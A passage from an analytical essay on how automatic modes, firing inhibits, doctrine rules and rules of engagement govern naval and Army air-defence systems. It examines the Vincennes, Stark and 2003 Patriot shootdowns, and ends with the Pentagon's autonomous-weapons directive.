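AND   closest point of approach < 2 km
AND   identity is not "friend"
THEN  engage in Auto SM
```

| Track | Range, height, speed | Statement 1 alone | Both statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea-skimming missile | 18 km, 8 m, 290 m/s | Computer fires | Computer fires, but the settings conflict from 15 km |
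| Climbing airliner | 18 km, 3,500 m, 190 m/s | No match: too high and too slow | No match: too high and too far away |
| Friendly fighter with a dead transponder | 12 km, 300 m, 140 m/s | No match: too high and too slow | Computer prepares a shot |
| Slow drone | 12 km, 40 m, 50 m/s | No match: too slow | Computer prepares a shot |

Under the first statement, the airliner fails the speed and height tests, but its speed is only 10 m/s below the minimum. If it accelerates past that minimum, only its height will exclude it. The drone fails only the speed test, but that is enough for it to get through the defence.

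The second statement covers the drone, but it also covers the fighter, which is descending to land on a carrier. The crew meant it for slow drones, but it sets a minimum speed and no maximum, so it covers almost anything low that is coming towards the ship. In Auto SM, a human can still refuse the shot. If the crew copied these conditions into a saturation package and changed the setting to Auto-Special, the computer would fire at the fighter unless somebody stopped it.

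About ten seconds after the moment in the table, the missile comes within 15 km and meets both statements, one of which calls for an automatic shot and the other for a human's consent. The second statement has no effect on the missile's handling if the computer gives priority to the more automatic setting, but if the more cautious one takes priority, a rule that the crew wrote for drones weakens the ship's defence against missiles. In that case, if the first shot misses, the computer will need a human's consent for the next one, and the missile will travel 2.9 km for every ten seconds that takes.

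A maximum speed of 100 m/s in the second statement would solve both problems by excluding the fighter and the missile. The statement would still match the drone, but it would also match a helicopter at 70 m/s.

Because statements can overlap like this, Galluch's crews test them together as well as one at a time. The number of pairs to check rises from one with two statements to 190 with 20. In *Next Generation Combat Systems*, a set of slides from Bath's laboratory at Johns Hopkins, Schmid, Zitzman and colleagues (2005) wanted future systems to automate many more kinds of decision than Aegis doctrine does. They warned that more automation would make it harder to answer the question "what will the system do if I leave it alone".

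### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, during the war between Iran and Iraq, Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz after one group had fired at its helicopter. At 06:47 GMT, Iran Air flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iranian fighters also used. The ship's radar detected it 47 nautical miles away. According to the US Department of Defense inquiry, an operator labelled the track "unknown assumed enemy" under an order covering every track from Iran. The ship's own identity statement would not have applied that label, because the Airbus was far too low and slow to meet its criteria.

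The Airbus was sending a civil code, but an operator with a separate IFF control unit read a military Mode 2 code that the ship associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. He had selected the Airbus as it left the airfield, but the unit's range window stayed near Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds instead of following it. The inquiry concluded that the military code could have come from a military aircraft on the ground. A sailor then looked for the flight in the published timetable and missed it. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes this partly to the dark room, a difference in time zones and the flight's late departure.

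Scharre writes that an Iranian F-14 took off at about the same time and that the crew confused the two tracks. The inquiry describes no such take-off. The next aircraft to leave Bandar Abbas was a C-130 transport, which the radar detected only as the missiles were leaving the ship. The inquiry is more reliable on this point because it had the ship's data recordings, and its version makes the mistake worse, since the crew reported an F-14 when there was none.

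The crew told the captain, Will Rogers, that an F-14 was approaching. He told his commanders that he would fire at 20 nautical miles unless it turned away, and they agreed but told him to warn it first. The aircraft did not answer repeated radio warnings. One officer called out that it might be an airliner, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. Rogers held his fire when the aircraft reached 20 nautical miles. Over the next minute or two, people around him reported that it was descending and gaining speed, although the computer recorded it climbing throughout. Rogers turned the firing key at 06:54:05. The first of two missiles hit the Airbus 38 seconds later, at 13,500 feet and 8 nautical miles from the ship. All 290 people on board died.

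The recordings show that people carried out the engagement, using manual steps that Auto-Special would not have required. One operator pressed the button that requests a guidance radar 23 times without effect, because the officer coordinating the air defence had not completed the steps to authorise it. That officer pressed "engage" four times before choosing a weapon, and chose one only after Rogers had turned the key. Another button press authorised the launch three seconds before the first missile left.

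Censors blacked out the first item in the inquiry's list of the ship's doctrine, so the published report does not show whether any weapons statement was active. According to the report, one of the ship's two Phalanx guns was in automatic mode with its fire on hold, and the other was out of order.

Under the published alert rule, the Airbus should have set off an alert, because it was inbound and passed through the band from 30 to 15 nautical miles. The inquiry found that no target did so "during the engagement period", but that phrase may refer only to the last minute or so, when the Airbus was already closer than 15 miles. An alert would hardly have helped, because the crew were already watching the aircraft but had misidentified it.

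### Would doctrine have held fire?

The Airbus was on a commercial route and sending a civil code, so Scharre argues that "[w]ell-crafted Aegis doctrine should not have fired". He thinks the Patriot crews of 2003 trusted automation too much, while the Vincennes crew, overwhelmed with information, could have benefited from more automation.

The inquiry partly supports him, as it found that the combat system had worked as designed and that Rogers "might not have engaged" if he had relied solely on its data. The computer had recorded only the civil code and a steadily rising height. Medical advisers thought that stress had led operators to fit the data to the attack they expected. A rule that tests the recorded height is unaffected by shouted reports that an aircraft is descending.

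How much that would have helped depends on how important the false reports were, and two senior officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about their importance. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that the height would have settled the matter, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still attack. He also thought the crew would probably have acted the same way without the F-14 label, because the track would have remained an assumed enemy. If Crowe was right, correcting the crew's errors would not necessarily have saved the Airbus, nor would using a rule that a captain had written on the same assumptions.

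The next table tries four hypothetical Auto-Special statements on flight 655 and on the attack that Rogers feared, by an F-14 at medium height.

| Hypothetical statement | Flight 655 | Attacking F-14 |
|---|---|---|
| Fire at fast tracks below 50 m | No shot | No shot |
| Fire at any assumed enemy approaching within 20 nautical miles | Shot | Shot |
| The same, but only if the track is descending | No shot | Shot only after it starts to descend |
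| The same as the second, except for aircraft in an airway that send a civil code | No shot | No shot if the pilot imitates an airliner |

Under three of the four, the computer would not have fired on the Airbus, though the first prevents this only because it excludes all aircraft at that height. Under the second, the computer would have fired at 20 nautical miles, where Rogers held fire. At the Airbus's speed of about 380 knots, that is roughly a minute and a half before he launched his missiles.

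Adding conditions to a doctrine statement would help only if they distinguished airliners from fighters, and few did in the Gulf. An Airbus normally climbed at 350 to 370 knots, and Iranian F-14s on patrol flew at 350 to 400. The ship detected no radar signals from the Airbus, but an F-14 could also fly with its radar off. The remaining signs were the airway, the civil code and the climb, and an attacker could imitate all three.

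US officers in 1988 took that possibility seriously. Crowe pointed out that an attacker might fly along an airway as a disguise. The inquiry held that commanders could not disregard an aircraft just because it was in an airway and sending a civil code, since it might be on a suicide mission. A captain who shared these views would probably have left out the exemption in the table's last row. Scharre's argument therefore depends heavily on the statement being "well-crafted". The people who would have written it had reasons not to exempt flight 655, even though the need for an exemption is clear in hindsight.

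Testing gives his argument better support. Ten airline flights were due to leave Bandar Abbas that Sunday, and flight 655 ran twice a week. If a crew had tested the second statement in the Gulf with weapons inhibited, it would have matched the first airliner that approached, and the captain would have had days to decide how to treat the others. That Sunday morning, Rogers had less than four minutes to decide after he first heard of a possible threat.

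Even a well-tested statement can depend on what people enter. Vincennes's operators entered the F-14 identification, and a rule that tested the track's identity would have acted on their mistake. The safest statements here would have tested the recorded height and IFF replies directly, and perhaps only warned the captain that his target was climbing and sending a civil code. The large screens in front of him could not display a track's height. Crowe recommended changing them to show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending, and Crist set out to correct the order to treat every track from Iran as an assumed enemy.

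### The safety record

When Scharre wrote in 2018, no Aegis ship had been involved in anything like the Vincennes shooting for nearly thirty years, although more than 80 US warships had the system and the Navy kept some of them deployed continuously. He credits the people who operate Aegis, their training and testing, and their constant concern with what could go wrong. He compares them with the Navy's submarine crews. Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat. It then started a strict inspection programme, and it has never lost a submarine certified under it.

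The comparison is too favourable to Aegis, because a submarine's hull has to hold on every dive, whereas a weapons statement can cause a wrong launch only while it is active. Galluch told Scharre that he was comfortable sailing "for months at a time with no active doctrine", as long as he had it tested and ready. He is only one captain, but he ran the centre that trains Aegis crews, so he was probably describing normal practice. If he was, the record mostly covers time when no weapons statement could have caused a launch.

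Assume that over 30 years the Navy had an average of 50 Aegis ships, with a third of them at sea at any time. That makes 500 ship-years at sea. If there were no accidents in that time, the formula for quiet weeks puts the true rate below 3/500, or one accident in about 167 ship-years, with 95% confidence. But if weapons doctrine was active for only 1% of that time, its record covers just 5 ship-years, and the same formula rules out only rates above 0.6 accidents per ship-year of active use. A clean record would therefore be consistent with doctrine that is excellent or quite dangerous. All these inputs are guesses, but any small share of active time leads to a similar result.

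The Navy leaves weapons doctrine off until a captain expects a fight, which limits the engagement envelope, probably effectively. This protects against badly written statements but not against a captain's bad decision to fire. The accident-free run ended in December 2024, when the Aegis cruiser Gettysburg shot down a US fighter, and investigators again blamed the captain's decision to fire. Both shootings began with a wrong identification. Statements that label tracks and schedule IFF challenges can be active even when weapons doctrine is off, and an error in one of them could mislead a crew into a shot that nobody would count as an automation accident.

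The Red Sea is a harder test of weapons doctrine than those decades of patrols. Since late 2023, captains there have faced Houthi missiles and drones, the kind of threat for which review boards write saturation packages, while operating near friendly aircraft and merchant ships. An hour with weapons doctrine active in those conditions is better evidence of its safety than months of sailing with it off. Judging its safety properly would require knowing how many such hours there were, which settings the captains chose, and how often a crew had to stop the computer from engaging the wrong track.

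## Automatic modes, time limits and firing inhibits

A rule for automatic fire is dangerous only while the system is free to act on it. Crews control that freedom with two settings, the operating mode and the firing inhibit. A launch requires

match AND inhibit off AND (automatic mode OR consent),

where "match" means that a track meets every other condition of the envelope.

In semi-automatic mode, a crew that switches the firing inhibit off early still has to approve the shot. In automatic mode, only the inhibit prevents the system from firing at a track that matches its criteria, so switching it off while such a track is on the screen fires the weapon. A US Patriot unit killed a Navy pilot this way in 2003.

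### The switches on Patriot, Phalanx and Aegis

Patriot inherited its automatic mode from Safeguard, whose computer ran most of the battle once the operators authorised it. Hawley recalls that when the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told units in its guidance not to use the automatic mode. Operators can choose which kinds of target the mode covers. According to Scharre, a battery can be automatic against ballistic missiles and semi-automatic against anti-radiation missiles. The setting follows the computer's classification, so if the computer classifies an aircraft as a ballistic missile, the ballistic missile setting applies to it.

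Patriot's launchers have their own standby setting, in which the battery keeps tracking targets but can't fire until someone brings the launchers to ready.

Sailors control Phalanx from a panel near the gun or from another in the combat information center. *Close-In Weapon System Radar*, a US Navy training text, describes an automatic mode and a manual one, in which the operator fires the gun after the computer displays "recommend fire". An override lets the operator break off an engagement. Official inquiries mention two further settings. The frigate USS Stark had its gun in stand-by in 1987, and USS Vincennes had one in automatic mode with its fire on hold in 1988. The hold presumably stops the gun from firing while it keeps tracking, but public accounts do not explain whether the hold works through software or wiring.

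On an Aegis ship, the Fire Inhibit Switch is a key. When the key is inserted, a red light shows that the weapons are disabled. Turning the key to the right changes the light to green and enables the weapons. While the light is red, or the key is out, no voltage can reach a missile to launch it. A programming error can't bypass this, so crews can safely test their doctrine statements against real air traffic.

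| System | What makes fire automatic | What blocks it |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot | Automatic mode, set separately for different kinds of target | Launchers in standby |
| Phalanx | Automatic mode | Hold fire or stand-by |
| Aegis | An active Auto-Special statement | Key turned to red or removed |

The Aegis key covers all the ship's weapons, so turning it to red blocks necessary shots as well as mistaken ones. In the simulator demonstration Scharre watched, the tactical action officer turned the key back to red as soon as each missile launched. If incoming missiles arrived seconds apart, the officer would have to keep turning the key or leave it on green. Scharre doesn't report which option captains prefer.

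### How long automatic mode lasts

An envelope could also limit automatic fire by time, for example by allowing it for 15 minutes and then returning the system to semi-automatic mode. Public descriptions of Patriot, Phalanx and Aegis mention no such timer, though the detailed manuals are secret and may describe one. On the public evidence, automatic mode lasts until someone changes the setting, and only procedure governs when they should do so.

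These procedures tie automatic fire to events. Captain Galluch would activate weapons doctrine only when he expected a fight, and a C-RAM sector near a busy helicopter base might stay open for only a few minutes at a time. In each case, someone has to notice when conditions change. By one account, USS Jarrett's Phalanx was still in automatic mode when it hit the battleship Missouri in 1991, although the real missile attack was over.

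A timer would limit how long automatic mode stays on when a crew forgets to switch it off. Suppose a crew uses the mode 40 times during a deployment and needs it for 10 minutes each time, but on two occasions leaves it on for two extra hours each. Those lapses account for 240 of the 640 minutes spent in automatic mode, and a 15-minute timer would cut the 240 minutes to 10. However, the timer could also run out during a raid, when the crew would be least likely to notice that the system now needed their consent to fire.

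Patriot's first days in combat show how much the time spent in automatic mode matters. According to the Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets*, computers controlled the batteries' fire when the 1991 air campaign began, and soldiers had no part in deciding whether to shoot. Stray signals from friendly radar aircraft, jamming equipment and airport radars entered through the back of the radar, and the software turned some of them into tracks. The department counted 20 false targets, at which the batteries fired 22 missiles by one report and 24 by another. The Army credited one battery with intercepting a Scud, an Iraqi ballistic missile, on 18 January, two days before the first real missile attack on that part of the theatre.

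Units then changed their procedures so that operators decided when to fire. The department found no launches at false targets after 23 January. Technicians also corrected the software and put makeshift shrouds on the backs of the radars, so it is unclear how much the change of mode contributed.

Tying automatic mode to raid warnings might have prevented most of these launches, since satellites gave no warning of the false targets on 18 January. Limiting automatic mode to the ten minutes after each warning would still have covered the flight of an Iraqi Al Hussein missile, which MIT OpenCourseWare puts at six to seven minutes. There were at least 60 false alarms. Most came from the satellites, mainly because heat sources such as bombs and flares were mistaken for launches. If there were also 60 genuine warnings, a figure chosen for illustration, the batteries would have spent 20 hours of the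 43-day war in automatic mode, or about 2%. If 20 false targets had appeared at random times, an average of 0.4 would have fallen within those hours. The true figure would have been higher, because the false alarms and the false targets were both most common early in the war.

This limit might also leave a crew only three or four minutes to change mode before the missile arrived, because the warnings took some minutes to reach the batteries. If the satellites missed a launch altogether, the battery would still need a person's consent to fire when the missile arrived.

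### The F/A-18 of 2 April 2003

By 2003 Patriot units were again using automatic mode against ballistic missiles. One of them mistook Tornado ZG710 for an anti-radiation missile and shot it down. Scharre reports that commanders then ordered batteries to use semi-automatic mode against anti-radiation missiles and to keep their launchers in standby. Hawley thinks the commanders wanted a "second look" before any shot. They left the batteries in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, which allow little time for a decision.

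As a result, the number of human actions needed for a launch depended on how the computer classified the track:

| Class of track | Mode | Human actions before a launch |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-radiation missile | Semi-automatic | Bring the launchers to ready, then authorise the shot |
| Ballistic missile | Automatic | Bring the launchers to ready |

On 2 April, the Patriot units supporting the advance on Baghdad were lined up along the main highway from Kuwait instead of spread out to cover an area as usual, which may have caused their radars to interfere with each other. A ballistic missile appeared on their screens, apparently heading for them. Two batteries reported it to their command centre, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*.

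The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley writes that the director wanted only to prepare for an engagement and either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles. A launcher reached ready status and fired two PAC-3 interceptors, by Scharre's count.

The interceptors flew to where the radar had placed the ballistic missile, but there was no missile. They switched on their seekers and detected a US Navy F/A-18C. Its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was returning to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk with another jet. He saw the interceptors, radioed a warning and tried to evade them, but both hit his aircraft and killed him. He was 30, and Riggs (2004), in *Blue On Blue*, calls him the only US Navy pilot lost in combat in Iraq.

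According to Scharre, White's transponder was working and Patriot's radar showed his jet as an aircraft. A rule against firing at tracks with a friendly transponder reply would not have saved him, because his replies were linked to his own track and the battery fired at a different one.

The official summary gives a different account. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, US Central Command's investigators found that a battery had mistaken the jet for a missile, and that the command centre had then designated the jet's flight path as a missile track. Hawley also wrote in 2007 that the system had misclassified the F/A-18, but ten years later he described a false track caused by electromagnetic interference, as Scharre does. The later version is more convincing if Scharre is right that the radar showed the jet correctly at the same time. Interference between the two batteries'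 radars could also explain their matching reports, which would otherwise seem to point to a real object.

The sources also disagree about blame. NBC News reports that soldiers violated standard launch procedures, though the official summary did not say which ones. Hawley argues that the crews did what they were trained to do. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to stop the engagement after the launch, but Hawley considers this a judgement made with hindsight.

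### Preparation or permission

The standby setting prevented firing for as long as the launchers stayed in it. But someone would normally lift it only when a threatening track appeared, and by then the automatic mode already had a target. On 2 April, the false track matched the criteria for engagement and the batteries were in automatic mode, so bringing the launchers to ready was enough to make them fire. The same order would have launched nothing if the screen had been empty, so crews could have given it many times without discovering the danger.

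The wording of the order made the mistake easier because it is the same in both modes. Bringing launchers to ready in semi-automatic mode only prepares them, since someone must still authorise the shot, but in automatic mode it permits them to fire. The director who gave the order was at the battalion's command post, and the batteries were elsewhere, in automatic mode.

Aegis crews treat their key as permission to fire. In the Auto-Special demonstration, the sailors activated the doctrine with the key on red and brought up a simulated threat. They turned the key only when Galluch ordered it, knowing the computer would then fire. The key has no other purpose, and its green light means the weapons are live. The people who turn it work in the same room as those who activate the doctrine.

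The hardware alone doesn't account for the difference, because standby also prevented a launch until somebody lifted it, and an Aegis ship with Auto-Special active fires within seconds of the key turning green. Turning the key can also mean either preparing to fire or firing. In the manual demonstration, Galluch had the key turned first and gave the order to fire afterwards. An officer used to that sequence could turn the key as preparation while an Auto-Special statement was active and launch a missile by accident. Crews normally keep weapons doctrine off, and activating it is the captain's responsibility, so an officer who turns the key is more likely to know if a statement is active.

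A firing inhibit cannot prevent a mistaken engagement if someone misidentifies the target and lifts the inhibit. The captain of the Vincennes turned his firing key deliberately, believing the airliner was a fighter.

Patriot's commanders could have removed the ambiguity by using semi-automatic mode against ballistic missiles too, so that the order to bring launchers to ready meant what the director intended. Commanders barred crews from using fully automatic launcher modes after White's death, according to Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*. Alternatively, they could have kept automatic mode but replaced the ready order with an explicit one, such as "release automatic fire", and required each battery to state its mode before obeying. That exchange would take a few seconds, and even a three-minute missile flight would usually leave time for it.

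### USS Stark

Keeping a weapon out of automatic mode has its own risks. On 17 May 1987, an Iraqi Mirage fighter fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf. Both hit, killing 37 sailors, and the ship fired no weapons. The official inquiry, led by Rear Admiral Grant Sharp and later released in redacted form (Department of the Navy, 2018), found that the ship's Phalanx was in stand-by throughout the attack. Nobody had switched it even to manual mode, in which an operator could have fired on the computer's recommendation.

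The inquiry's timeline shows how long the crew had to change the setting:

| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 20:50 | The technician who operates Phalanx leaves his post to go to the toilet |
| 20:58 | The ship's radar detects the Mirage |
| 21:02 | The tactical action officer learns that it will pass within 4 nautical miles |
| 21:03 | An operator asks to send a radio warning, and the officer answers, "No, wait" |
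| 21:05 | The Mirage turns towards the ship at 32.5 nautical miles, and nobody notices |
| 21:07 | The Mirage launches its first missile, and the officer notices the turn |
| 21:08 | The Mirage launches its second missile, and the crew sends two radio warnings |
| 21:09 | Both missiles hit, 20 to 30 seconds apart |

The crew had 11 minutes between detecting the aircraft and the first hit, and about two minutes between the first launch and that hit. The technician's senior had let him leave without telling the tactical action officer, and had to send another sailor to look for him at 21:04. When the watch needed the weapons control console, the executive officer, the ship's second in command, was sitting at it and had to get up.

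The officers also disagreed about the ship's alert state. The captain, Glenn Brindel, thought it was Condition III Yellow, while the watch thought it was the lower one, White. A U.S. Naval Institute article explains that the weapons control officer had not started up his console because he believed White was in force. If the alert state determines when a weapon is ready, a misunderstanding like this can leave the weapon off when the captain expects it to be on.

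Brindel gave reporters a different account three days after the attack, saying that the crew was switching Phalanx from manual to automatic when the first missile struck (Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*). He also said he was in the ship's command centre at the time, whereas the inquiry placed him in his cabin until the first hit. The inquiry is more reliable, because its members questioned the crew and compared their statements with recordings of radio traffic. A Navy review recommended courts-martial for Brindel and the tactical action officer. The Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers* reports that both instead received reprimands and left the Navy.

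#### Would automatic mode have saved the ship?

According to the Naval Institute's article, Stark's Phalanx gun might have stopped both missiles if the crew had set it to automatic and turned the ship. The gun faced aft and could swing about 150° to either side, so its arc on the port side ended at about 330°, measured clockwise from the bow. The ship was heading 300° and the missiles came from due west (270°), so they approached at 330° from the bow, at the edge of the gun's blind zone. A 30° turn to the right would have put them at 300° from the bow, well inside the arc. The crew held the same course from the first radar contact until both missiles had hit.

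Even with the right setting, an interception was far from certain, because the gun's condition was doubtful. It had intermittently failed one of its operating tests, which investigators later traced to a badly connected wire, and the crew had not fired it for calibration since 22 March. Brindel's combat systems officer had told him that it would still work in an override mode called Battle Short.

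Brindel told reporters that the crew normally kept Phalanx in manual mode because in automatic it might shoot at harmless low-flying aircraft. This was a reasonable worry. According to the Naval Institute's article, Iraqi aircraft had flown about 330 similar missions in nine months and hit 40 ships, none of them US warships. A crew that used automatic mode whenever an Iraqi aircraft was nearby would have risked shooting down many that were not attacking the ship.

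However, the crew could have waited to switch on automatic mode until the Mirage turned towards them, about four minutes before the first hit. The officer noticed the turn two minutes late, but there was probably still time to change the gun's setting, though perhaps not to turn the ship as well. A time limit based on the aircraft's course would have addressed Brindel's worry about harmless aircraft, but it would have required somebody to watch for the turn.

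Three days earlier, according to the same article, the destroyer USS Coontz had prepared for a similar attack without using automatic fire. When an Iraqi Mirage came within 39 miles, the crew asked the pilot to identify himself. While waiting for an answer, they turned the ship broadside, put a missile on the launcher and armed the chaff. The Mirage never turned towards Coontz, so these preparations were not tested.

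## Rules of engagement and weapons policy above the console

Standing orders limit which modes and switch positions crews may choose. They specify how sure a crew must be of a target's identity, who may permit a shot, and what the crew may do if it comes under attack. These orders are subject to national policy on autonomous weapons, which may one day be subject to a treaty. Unlike the Aegis firing key, none of these rules physically blocks a launch. They affect the weapon only when somebody turns them into a setting or follows them by hand.

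### Free, tight and hold

The most general of these orders is the weapons control status, which has three levels:

- **Weapons free:** the unit may fire at anything it has not identified as friendly.
- **Weapons tight:** the unit may fire only at targets it has identified as hostile.
- **Weapons hold:** the unit may fire only in self-defence or on a specific order.

A status panel in Patriot's control station shows the weapons control status beside the defence condition and any attack warnings. In *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study*, Bertuccelli (2004) suspects that the panel adds to the crew's fear.

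The only difference between weapons free and weapons tight is that a battery may fire on unknown tracks under weapons free. In the invented scoring system described earlier, a jet returning along its corridor with a dead transponder scored −10 and counted as unknown, so weapons tight would have barred the battery from firing on it. The jet that had also strayed from the corridor scored −50 and counted as hostile, so the battery could have fired on it under either order. Weapons tight also lets attackers through if the battery can't identify them in time. If it can label only seven of ten attacking aircraft as hostile, it may not fire on the other three.

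The status works differently in each operating mode:

| Status | Semi-automatic mode | Automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| Free | The crew may approve shots at hostile and unknown tracks | The computer fires at hostile and unknown tracks that meet its other criteria |
| Tight | The crew may approve shots only at hostile tracks | The computer's settings must exclude unknown tracks, or the crew must stop each shot at one |
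| Hold | The crew approves nothing without a specific order, except in self-defence | The mode contradicts the order, so the crew must change the mode or inhibit the weapon |

In semi-automatic mode a person applies the order to each shot, so a new order takes effect as soon as the crew hears it. In automatic mode the system keeps applying the old order until somebody changes the settings. If headquarters changes the order from weapons free to weapons tight at 14:00 and the crew finishes changing the settings at 14:06, the battery can still fire for six minutes at unknown aircraft that it no longer has permission to engage.

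Commanders can give different orders for different kinds of target. For example, they can hold fire against aircraft but leave weapons free against ballistic missiles, which makes sense where no friendly unit is firing ballistic missiles towards the battery. As with Patriot's separate modes, though, a friendly aircraft that the computer misclassifies as a ballistic missile loses the protection of the hold order.

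### The self-defence exception

A unit may defend itself even under weapons hold. US rules of engagement treat self-defence as both a right and a duty of the unit's commander, whether an attack is imminent or has already begun. Without this exception, a battery might be destroyed while waiting for permission to fire at a missile heading for its radar.

The exception adds an "or" to the rule. A unit may fire if

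(its orders permit the shot) OR (it is under attack).

Tightening the identification condition does not tighten the self-defence condition. Suppose that under weapons free a battery would wrongly fire at five friendly aircraft in a campaign, four because it could not identify them and one because the computer mistook it for a missile aimed at the battery. Weapons hold would prevent the first four errors but not the fifth, because it still permits fire in self-defence. The unit normally judges whether it is under attack by using the same tracks, with the same errors, that it uses for everything else.

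The Patriot battery that mistook a British Tornado for an anti-radiation missile in 2003 fired under the self-defence exception. Hawley calls the shot a permissible self-defence engagement, and a stricter order about aircraft would not have prevented it. The Gettysburg's crew also called their first shot self-defence when they fired at a US fighter in 2024.

The exception's scope depends on whom the unit is defending. US commanders may defend other US forces nearby as well as their own unit. A ship protecting only itself can ignore a track that will pass 10 km away, but if it is also protecting a ship 10 km away, that track may be an attack. As the protected group gets wider, a larger number of friendly aircraft will appear to threaten it.

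A commander can narrow the exception without abolishing it, for instance by requiring a person's consent or a second sensor's confirmation before a self-defence shot. Either check takes time, and an anti-radiation missile flying at 600 m/s covers 25 km in about 42 seconds. A battery may also be able to defend itself against such a missile by switching off the radar the missile is homing on, but it then cannot detect other incoming threats.

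### Engagement authority

Someone must also have engagement authority, the right to order or permit the shot. Commanders can keep this authority at a high headquarters, where officers see more of the air traffic, or delegate it to a battery that can act sooner. They can also keep the decision on aircraft and delegate the one on ballistic missiles.

Army Patriot units work under the operational control of the Air Force. After a battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April 2003, the Air Force withdrew all their engagement authority, including the authority to fire in self-defence. This closed the gap left by the self-defence exception, but each shot now needed specific permission from the Air Force. Hawley judged that the decision in essence "took Patriot out of the fight".

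Bertuccelli's estimates of how long an engagement takes allow a rough check. He puts detecting a launch at 20 seconds, verifying and identifying the target at 10 to 60 seconds, and choosing a launcher and loading its missile with data at 20 seconds. That makes 50 to 100 seconds before an interceptor leaves. If the interceptor then flies for 30 seconds (an assumed figure), the time left for asking permission and getting an answer is as follows:

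| Iraqi missile | Flight time | Time left for permission |
|---|---|---|
| Al Samoud | 3 to 4 minutes | 50 to 160 seconds |
| Al Hussein | 6 to 7 minutes | 230 to 340 seconds |

An officer waiting on an open line could answer within 50 seconds, but perhaps not if several batteries called at once. The battery that shot down the Tornado could reach its battalion only through a radio relay, so it might not have got through. Hawley's claim that the time is often too short is plausible for shorter flights, but "out of the fight" is somewhat too strong for longer ones, at least if the battery detected the missile soon after launch.

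The Air Force took a real risk by withdrawing the battalions' authority to fire. Hawley reports no Patriot launches after the withdrawal, so all nine engagements of ballistic missiles must have come in the first two weeks of the war. Had Iraq kept firing at that rate, Patriot would have faced about nine more in the next two weeks. But Patriot had also shot down two allied aircraft in the first two weeks. A less drastic answer would have been to leave the battalions authority over ballistic missiles but require semi-automatic mode. False tracks would still have been a danger, but a crew would have had to approve a shot at one.

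The Army also changed Patriot's chain of command to add oversight of engagement decisions. Hawley wrote in 2017 that restrictions similar to those of 2003 were still in place and that the Air Force retained engagement authority for any Patriot shot. A commander who retains this authority may still delegate some of it in advance, so a battery did not necessarily have to call for permission before each launch.

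His statement also does not establish who held the authority during the war with Iran in 2026. Large missile and drone attacks make it harder to ask permission for every shot than it was in 2003, so commanders had a strong reason to delegate, but it is unclear how much they did.

### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense sets out its general policy in *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Like the older requirement of "positive human control", this phrase has no clear definition.

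The directive is more concrete about time and area. Testing and training must give sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within a timeframe and geographic area consistent with what its commander and operators intend. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further operator input. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, notes that the 2012 version limited only time. He concludes that the Pentagon cannot field an autonomous weapon without bounds on both, but he adds that the new wording requires "sufficient confidence" where the old wording required the department to "ensure" the result.

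The rule sets no specific limit in minutes or kilometres, and it restricts the engagement rather than the operating mode. A Phalanx gun that fires for two seconds at a target 1,500 m away easily satisfies it, even if the crew left the gun in automatic mode for hours after the danger passed.

Another clause, which requires the controls to indicate clearly which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform, fits the record of accidents better. In the F/A-18 shooting, an officer ordered launchers to ready without realising that the system would then fire. A warning of this beside the launcher control might have prevented the launch if somebody at the battery had read it and questioned the order.

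#### The exemption for air defences

Most new autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development, and again before they enter service. The directive exempts weapons that meet all of these conditions:

- an operator supervises the weapon;
- it engages only "materiel targets", meaning equipment and not people;
- it provides local defence against attacks that are time-critical or large enough to saturate the defence;
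- it protects an installation with people in it, or a vehicle, ship or aircraft with people on board.

Aegis, Patriot, Phalanx and C-RAM all fit this description when they defend crewed ships and bases. The case for exempting them is that incoming missiles leave little time, the targets are objects, and the services have used such weapons for decades. But an aircraft is also an object, even with a crew inside, and Scharre lists aircraft among the objects that supervised weapons may target. The two Patriot shootings that killed three allied airmen in 2003 were therefore engagements of materiel targets.

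The exemption also depends on how the Pentagon intends a weapon to be used, and does not require crews to switch off automatic mode when no sudden or massed attack is under way. The directive requires a new senior review if an approved weapon changes substantially, for example in its algorithms or targets, but not if the weapon is a defence that still qualifies for the exemption. Such a defence still goes through the ordinary weapons approval process, and since 2023 officials have had to document why it qualifies.

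The 2023 version widened the exemption in two ways. The weapon no longer has to be in the same place as the people it protects, so there may be nobody beside it to shut it down by hand. Supervised weapons may also now defend crewless vehicles and vessels without senior review, even if the attack is neither time-critical nor massed.

Few weapons seem to have faced the full review, and a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that none had been required to. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive most of the review for urgent military need. Congress has since enacted a provision on notification of these waivers, which AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* summarises.

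#### A revision under way

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command but also for faster adoption. The update was due by 3 September, but the Pentagon had apparently not published one by early December, so the 2023 text remains the latest public version. By then Senator Gallego's office had released a letter asking the Pentagon, among other things, how the new directive would prevent autonomous or AI-enabled systems from firing on US personnel.

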